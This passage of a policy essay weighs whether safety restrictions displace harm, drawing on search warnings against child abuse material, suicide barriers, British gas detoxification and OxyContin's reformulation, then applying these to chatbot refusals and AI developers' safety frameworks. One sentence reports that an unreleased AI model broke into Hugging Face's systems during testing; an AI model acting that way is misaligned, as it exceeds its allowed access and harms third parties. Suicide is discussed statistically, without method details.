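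The comparison covers only one place users could have gone. Steel could not rule out that some moved to Tor or to peer-to-peer networks, where users share files directly with each other and no company can filter the files. Both require extra software, which probably deterred some people, but those who made the effort may have found more material than they ever had through Google.

The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the companies' measures caused the whole drop. Searches began to fall in July, four months before the companies announced the measures. Publicity and fear of the police may have caused part of the drop, or the companies may have made some changes before announcing them. Some users may also have switched to new slang that wasn't on Steel's list.

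The fall appears to have lasted. By 2018, Google was reporting a thirteenfold reduction in these searches, or about 92%, according to *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026). This is Google's own figure and covers only Google. Smith, Frost and Fisher work for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children.

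### Experiments with a fake website

Steel's data can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of removing the material, but randomised experiments can, because researchers can show people a warning and still let them continue. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reported the first of three such trials.

The researchers built a working bodybuilding website and advertised it to young Australian men on social media. The site carried fake advertisements for another site that claimed to show women just over 18, which served as a legal stand-in for abuse material. The researchers randomly sent each man who clicked on one of these advertisements either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. They then counted how many men clicked "enter" on the entrance page, which led only to a maintenance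 notice.

The second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography in exchange for uploading a sexual picture of a woman. The third, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), used the same kind of site as the first trial and added messages that offered help.

| Trial | Participants | Continued without a warning | Continued after a warning |
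|---|---|---|---|
| First | 419 | 73% | 48% (possible arrest) |
| Second | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| Third | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

The warnings in the table turned back between 28% and 53% of the men who would otherwise have continued. The individual groups were small. In the first trial, 100 men saw no warning and 99 saw the arrest warning, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes. The true gap between the shares of those two groups who continued could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points. But fewer men continued after warnings in all three trials, and CrimeSolutions gives the method its top rating, "effective".

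None of the trials followed the men to other websites. But a man who turned back could have reached the site with one more click, so he had little reason to look for another like it. Someone whose search engine has removed the results, by contrast, may still want the material and knows only that this product doesn't have it.

### The Pornhub chatbot

In February 2021, two months after deleting most of its videos, Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users who entered search terms that Pornhub's owner associated with child abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that told these users about Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the results.

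| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one warning, May 2022 to April 2023 | 2,178,513 |
| Saw only one warning | 1,784,093 (82%) |
| Searched again and saw at least one more | 394,420 (18%) |
| Saw more than seven | About 3,400 (0.2%) |
| Requests to the chatbot for more information, March 2022 to August 2023 | 1,656 |
| Visits to the Stop It Now website from the chatbot | 490 |
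| Identified contacts with the helpline | 68, from 46 people |

The 82% is a share of sessions, not the share of people whom the warning stopped. A session here is the history attached to one browser's tracking cookie. Anyone who returned in a private window or on another device counted as a new session, so the share of people who searched again was probably above 18%. There is also no data from before the warnings began, so nobody knows how many users would have made only one such search anyway. Some of the terms that triggered the warning were ambiguous, and some users had probably not been looking for abuse material at all.

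A comparison of three Julys gives better evidence about the chatbot itself. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, about 0.101% of all UK searches on Pornhub triggered the warning. The figure was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Pornhub had temporarily switched the chatbot off. This suggests that the chatbot reduced these searches by roughly a tenth to a fifth. But Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, which makes the comparison with July 2023 less certain.

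The evaluators could not see users who left for other sites. They acknowledge that some of the people they describe as desisting may have realised that Pornhub didn't have the material and gone elsewhere. However, users who began a session with a forbidden search typically went on to watch legal videos on Pornhub, about as many as other warned users did. This looks more like switching to something less harmful on the same site than immediately looking for the material elsewhere, although a person could do both.

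### Newer warnings on Google and the dark web

In February 2025, Google redesigned its warning to emphasise confidential help instead of ways to report illegal content. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared almost 700,000 search sessions in nine countries with the new warning to about 370,000 in five countries with no warning. The redesign cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.0.

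This is the benefit of a better warning over an older one, so we can infer little from it about the effect of having a warning at all. Although Umbach and several co-authors work for Google, they could not measure displacement, because a user who gives up after a warning looks the same in Google's records as one who switches to Tor.

Some dark web services now show warnings too. Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network, blocks sexual searches and links to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches for abuse material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total searches doubled. Displacement is still a problem, because Ahmia users can try another Tor search engine. Demand on Ahmia also remains high. It blocked about 22,000 searches a day in the second half of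 2025, though its broad list of banned terms probably catches some people looking for legal pornography.

The share of users who click for help varies enormously between products.

| Where the warning appeared | Led to a click for help |
|---|---|
| Pornhub chatbot, UK, 2022 to 2023 | About 0.02% of displays |
| Google, nine countries, 2025 | 0.73% of sessions |
| Mega, an encrypted file storage service, since 2024 | 1% to 2% of warnings |
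| Ahmia, June to November 2025 | 12.4% of warnings |

Page design probably explains much of this range. Ahmia's users see little except the warning and its links, while Pornhub's users also see many videos. During the pandemic, Google accidentally removed the Stop It Now link from its British warning, and weekly visits to Stop It Now from the warning fell from about 200 to zero until Google restored the link.

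A warning can also send more people to a self-help page without reducing searches for abuse material on the site that shows it. When Ahmia introduced new warnings in September 2025, the click rate for the self-help page rose from 8.7% to 15.7%, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of searches that triggered a warning.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation estimates that its partners' warnings appeared at least 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and that users clicked for help 682,730 times, or on about 1% of warnings. The 70 million is a count of warnings, not people, and includes false alarms. On Mega, the click rate has fallen over time, possibly because users have got used to the message. Smith and colleagues say that refreshing a warning can reverse this decline. The click rate on Bing's British warning rose by 47% after Microsoft reworded it.

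Some AI chatbots now also carry these warnings, according to Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*, and Carroll (2026), in *More than 70 million warnings sent to people*, lists ChatGPT among the products. Neither source gives separate results for chatbots. Unlike most chatbot refusals, a warning about abuse material gives users who take it seriously a reason not to try a rival product, because the material is just as illegal there in most of the countries where these warnings appear.

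### Who turns back

Warnings seem to work best on people who are curious, new to the material or acting on impulse. The men in the Australian trials had come to read about bodybuilding and clicked on an advertisement they happened to see. Some people who called Stop It Now after using Pornhub had seen a single warning and were terrified that the police would come. Others were angry and wanted the helpline to switch the warning off.

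Persistent users are harder to stop. In Pornhub sessions with up to seven warnings, people searched for abuse material slightly less towards the end than at the beginning, but there was no such decline in sessions with eight or more. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with men who had viewed abuse images. Most had never seen an online warning, and those who had closed the page or ignored it. One recalled a message about illegal images and said, "I carried on." But the researchers recruited men who had been caught, so anyone a warning had stopped early would not be among them.

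People who keep searching after a warning may still be open to help. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were looking for abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure combines people who only thought about their behaviour with people who changed it. All respondents were still searching, so the survey missed anyone who had stopped for good.

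The effect on newcomers may matter most in the long run. Steel argues that people usually start with an ordinary search engine and learn there which forums and networks to use. Umbach and colleagues cite research in which most self-reported offenders said they first came across abuse material by accident on the open web. Steel doubts that this happens often, and offenders have an obvious reason to claim it was an accident. On either account, people usually first encounter the material on the ordinary web, so someone who turns back there may never learn where committed users go.

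## Suicide prevention and painkillers: two opposite results offline

Google's records can't show whether a user who turned back at a warning gave up or went to Tor. Official death statistics avoid this problem because they count a death wherever and however it happens. If a restriction only shifts deaths from one place or cause to another, the total stays the same. Two well-studied restrictions had opposite results. Total suicides fell in Britain after one means became less available, but total overdose deaths in the United States did not fall after one painkiller became harder to misuse.

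### Britain's change of gas supply

In the early 1960s, household gas in Britain was poisonous, and 40% of suicides in England and Wales involved it. Suppliers gradually removed the poison over the next decade or so. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that yearly suicides fell by 35% between 1963 and 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

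The table splits the totals for England and Wales using the 40% figure. The Scottish rates come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021), a systematic review.

| | Domestic gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1963 | About 2,290 | About 3,430 | 5,714 |
| England and Wales, 1975 | Almost none | About 3,690 | 3,693 |
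| Scotland, 1962 (per 100,000) | 4.21 | 4.89 | 9.10 |
| Scotland, 1975 (per 100,000) | 0.21 | 7.95 | 8.16 |

In England and Wales, the increase in suicides by other methods offset about 12% of the fall in gas deaths. The review also cites a higher estimate, a 28% rise in suicides by other methods. Applied to the 1963 figures, that rise would be about 960 extra deaths, less than half the number that gas had caused.

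Scotland looks much worse for prevention, because a rise in suicides by other methods offset about three quarters of the fall in gas deaths. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argue that the gas change coincided with this rise but didn't cause it. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, offer unemployment as a possible cause. From 1955 to 1980, it had a correlation of 0.88 with British suicides by other methods. Some of the increase might therefore have happened anyway, although two figures that both rise for years will correlate even if neither affects the other.

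Some people probably also switched methods. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less poisonous, while suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* similarly reports that another method became more common after the country restricted pesticides, but the increase was small compared with the fall in poisonings, and total suicides dropped sharply.

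The effect on total suicides is harder to see across countries. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025) summarises 62 evaluations of policies that restricted poisons. The median fall in suicides by poisoning was 1.18 per 100,000 people, but the median fall in all suicides was only 0.09. This could mean that people usually switched methods, but unrelated changes could also easily have hidden a real benefit, because the middle half of the results for all suicides ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. In Britain, gas caused such a large share of suicides that the effect of removing it was visible in the total.

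### Toronto's barrier and the second look

Toronto's Bloor Street Viaduct once had more suicides than any other bridge in the world except the Golden Gate Bridge. The city completed a barrier there in 2003. *Effect of a Barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on Suicide Rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) found that suicides at the viaduct fell from an average of 9.3 a year to none. But suicides at other bridges rose significantly, and the city's total number of suicides by jumping did not change, which looked like clear displacement.

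That study covered only the first four years. Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after it (*Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, 2017).

| Deaths per year in Toronto, adjusted for population growth | 1993 to 2003 | 2004 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.1 | 41.2 |
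| All suicides by jumping | 57.0 | 51.3 |
| Suicides by other means | 190.8 | 160.4 |

Over the longer period, deaths at other bridges were close to their old level. At the nearest comparable bridge, deaths rose during construction and for two years afterwards, then fell back. Total deaths from jumping fell by 5.7 a year, about two thirds of the reduction at the viaduct, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

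The longer study corrects the first one but doesn't prove that nobody went to another bridge or building instead. It has no comparison city, and suicides by other means fell by 16% over the same period. If deaths at other bridges and buildings had also fallen by 16%, there would have been about 11 fewer a year than there were, which is more than the yearly number at the viaduct before the barrier. Deaths at those other sites may not have followed that trend anyway, but the result depends heavily on what would have happened without the barrier.

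Sinyor and colleagues suggest that news coverage contributed to the early rise at other bridges. Between 1998 and 2003, the publications they searched ran 207 articles about the viaduct and suicide. About a quarter criticised the barrier, some on the grounds that people would find another way. Each extra article about the viaduct was associated with about 1% more bridge suicides the following year, but with 0.6% fewer suicides from buildings. Coverage was not significantly associated with the total number of suicides by jumping, so it explains a shift between places better than it explains why the total hadn't fallen after four years. A simpler explanation for the unchanged total is that a drop of nine deaths a year is hard to detect when the total is 57 and varies from year to year.

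A pooled analysis of six studies, cited by Sinyor and colleagues, found that deaths at other jumping sites rose by 44% after barriers went up, but total deaths by jumping still fell by 28%. A later analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* (2022), found that bridge barriers cut deaths on site by 84%. It found little change in deaths at nearby sites, with a plausible range from a 15% fall to a 20% rise.

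According to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (2013), a fence on the Ellington Bridge in Washington, DC, cut deaths there from 3.7 a year to 0.2. Deaths at the nearby Taft Bridge, an obvious substitute, went from 1.7 a year to 2.0. These are small numbers, but deaths at the Taft would have roughly tripled if most people had gone there instead.

*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (2023) used records for the whole Australian state of Victoria and found no increase in jumping suicides at other sites after Melbourne's West Gate Bridge got a barrier. Partial barriers have a weaker record. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (2024) examined four bridges in three countries and found that deaths fell significantly at only two.

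### The Golden Gate Bridge net

San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge has had safety nets along 95% of its length since January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues found that suicides there fell by 73%, from 2.48 a month before installation began to 0.67 a month in 2024 (*Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, 2025). Maxwell reports four deaths in 2025, compared with about 30 in a typical year before the nets (*Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*, 2026).

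The net clearly prevents most deaths at the bridge, but these figures can't show how many people died elsewhere. Shin and colleagues say they could not test for displacement or measure the effect on San Francisco's total, which was the main dispute before construction. That would require a register of the place and method of every suicide in the area, like Victoria's.

People in crisis also kept coming to the bridge. Staff and other people stepped in 132 times in 2024, or 11 times a month, up from about eight a month before the net was installed. The net may have given them more time to help, so their interventions may explain part of the fall in deaths.

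### Why many people don't try another way

The usual explanation is that suicidal crises are often brief and that people tend to have one particular means in mind. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues that a restriction can delay an attempt until the greatest danger has passed. It adds that removing a highly lethal means also saves some people who switch to a less deadly one. For example, if half the people affected tried another means that was half as deadly, deaths would still fall by 75%.

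The best-known evidence is a 1978 study of 515 people who went to the Golden Gate Bridge to die between 1937 and 1971 but were stopped by someone. *All It Took to Prevent Golden Gate Bridge Suicides Was People Caring* reports that 94% were still alive when the study followed up. This is strong evidence against the idea that people who are stopped once will inevitably die by suicide later. But a barrier alone provides neither the help they received from another person nor the treatment many may have had afterwards.

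Hospital records also suggest that the danger peaks early. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (2026) followed about 77,500 young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. Within a year, 8.3% had attempted suicide and 0.26% had died by suicide, and the risk of both was highest in the first month. *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder*, a Swedish study, found that many suicides after an attempt happened within a year, but the risk continued throughout the follow-up period.

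Suicidal thoughts can change much faster than this. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* (2026) includes a study in which ten adolescents already in treatment answered questions nine times a day for two weeks. Their desire to die varied significantly within hours, though such a small group of patients can't represent everyone at risk.

Some researchers reject the idea that suicide is usually impulsive. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that people who die by suicide have planned it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. If this is right, brief crises explain attempts better than they explain deaths. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone can think about suicide for years and be in acute danger for only a few hours at a time. A long-held plan may also depend on one place or means, which would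 make that place or means harder to replace.

### OxyContin's new formula

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller whose pills release a large dose slowly over 12 hours. Many people who misused it tampered with the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version much harder to tamper with. The new version was a safer default for patients, who got the same pain relief, but closer to a hard block for many people who misused the drug.

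Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin, an illegal opioid with similar effects, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after a decade with little change.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) tested whether the new pills caused that rise. Purdue changed the pills in every state at once, which left no unaffected state for comparison, so the researchers compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. If the new pills were driving people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common.

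Heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher, starting in the year after the drug's 2010 reformulation. Before 2010, heroin deaths had been at almost the same level in the high-misuse and low-misuse states and had followed almost the same trend. The misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the later rise.

Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. One percentage point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so this is about three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin. By this estimate, the new pills account for up to 80% of the nationwide rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

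Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. They statistically tested each month as a possible turning point in heroin deaths. September 2010, the month after Purdue changed the pills, fit the data best.

They also divided the states into four groups by whether each had been above or below the median for heroin deaths and for use of oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin. Heroin deaths rose substantially in all four groups, but most in states that had been above the median on both, which had many people at risk of switching and an established supply of heroin.

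Neither study found a fall in total deaths. Alpert and colleagues found no effect on overall overdose deaths, and Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pills prevented.

### Objections, and what happened later

Some researchers doubt that the new pills were so important. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022) calls the evidence on policy changes mixed and cites research that found people had begun switching to heroin before 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (2024) considers another possible cause in West Virginia, a general fall in the supply of prescription opioids.

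Both could have contributed, but neither easily explains such a sudden change in 2010. Evans and colleagues checked seven other opioids that the US government tracks, and none began to fall in the same quarter. Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they left out Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely.

In a survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% of 153 OxyContin users, mostly recruited through treatment programmes, said they had replaced it with other drugs, usually heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. If a third of users switched and total deaths stayed level, the substitutes were probably between one and three times as deadly as OxyContin had been. The lower figure assumes that everyone else faced the same risk as before, and the higher one that everyone else became completely safe. This is a rough estimate,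 and people in treatment may have been more likely than others to switch.

The longer-term results are worse. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes later work by Powell and Pacula, who concluded that the new pills eventually increased total overdose deaths in places where OxyContin misuse had been common. Between 2009 and 2017, the death rate rose by 27 per 100,000 in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. That gap is not the effect of the new pills alone, because these states are the two extremes and other causes of overdose deaths also differed between them. Deaths likely rose partly because people who had moved to illegal drugs were more exposed when fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, spread through the illegal supply.

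In an interview with the American Economic Association, Alpert said that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating addiction could work better. Treatment would reduce the demand that leads people to switch to a substitute. These studies show only that harder-to-misuse pills failed to reduce deaths when heroin was available and many users remained dependent, not that such pills must fail.

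### What separates the two cases

The clearest difference is how long the demand lasts. A suicidal crisis may ease while a person looks for another method, but someone dependent on opioids goes into withdrawal without them and will probably want them even more the next day. A delay therefore helps people in a suicidal crisis much more than people dependent on opioids.

How easily people can reach a substitute also matters, but it can't explain the different results alone. Few people seem to have switched from the Ellington Bridge to the Taft Bridge, although it was an easy alternative. Many OxyContin users switched to heroin even though they had to find an illegal dealer, especially where heroin was already common. A nearby substitute seems to matter most when demand lasts long enough for people to seek out the substitute.

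The substitutes also differed in how harmful they were compared with what they replaced. Someone who can't use a highly lethal means of suicide may survive an attempt by other means. People who switched from OxyContin to heroin went from pills with a known dose to a drug whose strength varied from one purchase to the next.

Britain changed the gas in every home, so nobody could switch to a supplier that still sold the old kind. Purdue changed only OxyContin, and other opioids stayed on the market. In this respect, a safety feature on one chatbot is more like the change to OxyContin than the change to gas.

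### How well the comparison fits AI

Information is easier to replace than gas or a bridge because people can copy it, and one copy can serve any number of readers. If one chatbot refuses to describe a method of suicide, a user may find the same description through another chatbot or an online suicide forum. The refusal can add delay and effort but can't make the information unavailable.

Delay may still save lives. The barrier in Washington left another bridge open nearby, and most of the deaths it prevented were not replaced by deaths there. But opening a second chatbot takes less than a minute, far less time than travelling to another bridge. Nobody has measured whether such a short delay gives a suicidal crisis enough time to ease.

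A chatbot conversation is also not a means of suicide. A bridge barrier stops people who are already in immediate danger, whereas a chatbot's answer usually comes earlier, and most people who mention suicide to a chatbot will not go on to attempt it. Refusing one request therefore probably prevents far fewer deaths on average than turning one person back at a bridge, and researchers would need to follow many more people to detect any effect.

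Conversation with a chatbot can also protect people. British households lost nothing useful when they switched to non-poisonous gas, because it still cooked their food, but a person who loses access to a chatbot may lose a source of comfort or a route to help. A chatbot that withholds dangerous details but continues the conversation works partly like a barrier and partly like the staff who approach people on the Golden Gate Bridge.

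The OxyContin case is more relevant to people who rely on a companion chatbot every day. They may want to talk again each evening, and switching to a rival app is easier than switching from OxyContin to heroin. But even strong attachment to a chatbot is not the same as physical dependence on opioids. The product they switch to may also be safer, since some general assistants gave far fewer harmful replies than the companion apps in the simulated crises described earlier.

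One person can fit both patterns. A teenager who talks to the same character every night may ask it about suicide only once, during a crisis that passes by morning. Declining to describe a method that night could help, even if the teenager would look for a new companion if the character were removed.

Early results may also mislead in studies of chatbots, as they did in both of these cases. In Toronto, the rise in suicides at other bridges faded after a few years, while the harm from OxyContin's new formula grew as the illegal drug supply became more dangerous. A study that follows chatbot users for two or three months could miss either kind of change.

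## How developers and lawmakers treat less careful rivals

AI companies know that a user they refuse can turn to a rival. Some have accounted for this in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release. If a competitor already offers something just as dangerous, extra caution may seem to drive business away without making anyone safer. Lawmakers can instead put the same duty on every company at once.

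### Marginal risk as a release rule

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If R is the total risk to society when a given set of products is available, then:

marginal risk of a new model = R(existing products + new model) − R(existing products)

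Suppose total risk is 10 when no dangerous model is on the market and 50 when there is at least one. The first company to release such a model adds 40, and a second company with an equally dangerous model adds nothing. Once both models are out, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not reduce the total, although withdrawing both would reduce it by 40.

The second model adds nothing here only because everyone who would misuse it is already using the first. Under the displacement formula, withholding a model doesn't reduce total harm if the displacement share multiplied by the relative harm is at least 1. The cases so far suggest that companies shouldn't assume this. Nudify sites were already easy to find when Grok began undressing people on X, yet most of Grok's images probably wouldn't have been made otherwise. A company that checks whether a rival product exists,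 but not how many people would switch to it, will tend to underestimate its own marginal risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a different objection, that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each release raises total risk by 2%, 35 releases double it. Each increase still looks minor because each company compares its model with a market that already includes all the earlier releases.

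If a safety threshold compares new models with a fixed baseline, a company can't cite last year's models to make this year's look harmless. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

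It is also unclear how much extra risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models in early 2026, so a dangerous ability that only closed models have today may soon be available for anyone to download. A closed developer's safeguards may then mainly delay harm, though the delay is useful if others use it to build defences.

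### An expected-harm model that leaves out rivals

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common unit for comparing companies' safety thresholds, and chose expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with AI and once without it, then add up the differences across all kinds of attack. The total is the extra harm from AI if anyone can use the model through a public service. To account for other ways of releasing the model, they multiply this total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for open weights.

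The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage. On that basis, publicly releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion. California and New York use $1 billion in damage as one test of a catastrophic risk. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under a public release.

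These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, the $500 billion estimate could be off by a factor of two to five, and the model leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. The legal threshold also applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. About 73% of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most advanced, but even if defenders prevented all of that, about $18 billion a year would remain.

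The model has no term for people who switch to a rival. It assumes that if a company cuts exposure by 90%, the harm also falls by 90%. To include displacement, it would need two more numbers: the share of excluded use that moves to another model (d) and the relative harm there (k). If A is the harm under public access and s is the exposure factor, then:

total harm = A × [s + (1 − s) × d × k]

The second number is partly measurable. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. An attacker who had to use GPT-5.5 instead would succeed about a third as often, though ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Nobody has measured d for cyberattackers.

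If d is 30% and k is one third, restricting exposure to 1.5% would leave $7.7 billion of extra harm instead of $1 billion. The restriction would still prevent 89% of the harm, but the company could not reach the benchmark alone. Even if it withdrew the model, about $6.8 billion of harm would still occur through its rival.

A full version would need separate values of d and k for different attackers, because professional criminals are more likely than amateurs to try another model and are better at using it. It would also need a rule for which company is responsible for harm that moves from one company's model to another's. If a company counts only the harm its own model causes, any restriction looks like a complete success, but if it must also count the harm that moves, it may look responsible for a rival's carelessness.

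### What three companies would do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all address the possibility that rivals will be less careful, but only OpenAI has a detailed procedure for relaxing its safeguards in response.

In April 2025, OpenAI added to its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under those requirements, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the higher "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards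 at "a level more protective".

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. It said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0, from February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections could set the pace.

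Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least specific of the three. Anterola and colleagues quote DeepMind's warning that the framework's measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". DeepMind also says in the framework that its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Framework | Response to a less careful rival | Conditions |
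|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, announce it, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, stay more protective |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keeps its own commitments but treats stronger measures as recommendations for the industry | No equivalent list |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May make adoption depend on what others do | No equivalent list |

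OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, which Fortune (2025) covered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the whole framework, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about the level of assurance OpenAI requires.

The four conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly or matching the worst company in the market. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and "more protective" is easy to satisfy when the rival has almost no protections. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless competitor could lead all of them to lower their safeguards to just above its level. Each might find that its own change barely affected overall risk, even though together the changes removed most of users' protection.

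The clause may not last in its present form. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library, during testing. Another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and concluded that Astra had reached that level.

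Voluntary frameworks can also differ on when safeguards are necessary. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the network test, but the company's policy no longer had a cyber threshold. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold to check Anthropic's decision against, though this doesn't mean it released the model carelessly.

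### The EU's stricter comparison

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies refer to models already on the market, but it restricts which ones. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

A signatory to the code may do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have had a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A company therefore can't justify a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's. Allowing that justification is the main weakness of a simple marginal risk test.

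The code's rules against theft come closer to a simple test. A company need not apply the code's security measures to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model for free. But a model weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task, so the exemption depends on how the company compares capabilities.

### Several models at once, and one company that waits

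Developers' threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe malicious users who choose different models for different parts of a project. Losing access to one model hinders these users less, because they already know how to use another.

The reports contain little information about how many people move to a rival after a refusal or a ban. An investigator at one company usually learns about a rival's model only when a user mentions it or leaves traces of its output. The investigator can't distinguish someone who gives up from someone who moves everything to a rival, because both stop using the product. The reports also concentrate on organised groups, which are more persistent than most people who make a harmful request. And someone may use two models because they prefer each for a different task, rather than because of a safety feature.

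Rivals also matter when a company slows its own development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

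The estimated delay of two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The remainder isn't the share displaced to rivals, partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and may make up some of the lost time itself. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it wouldn't count the benefit if those six weeks make Anthropic's next model harder to steal or misuse. Still, it suggests that one company can do much more to make its own models safer than to slow the whole industry.

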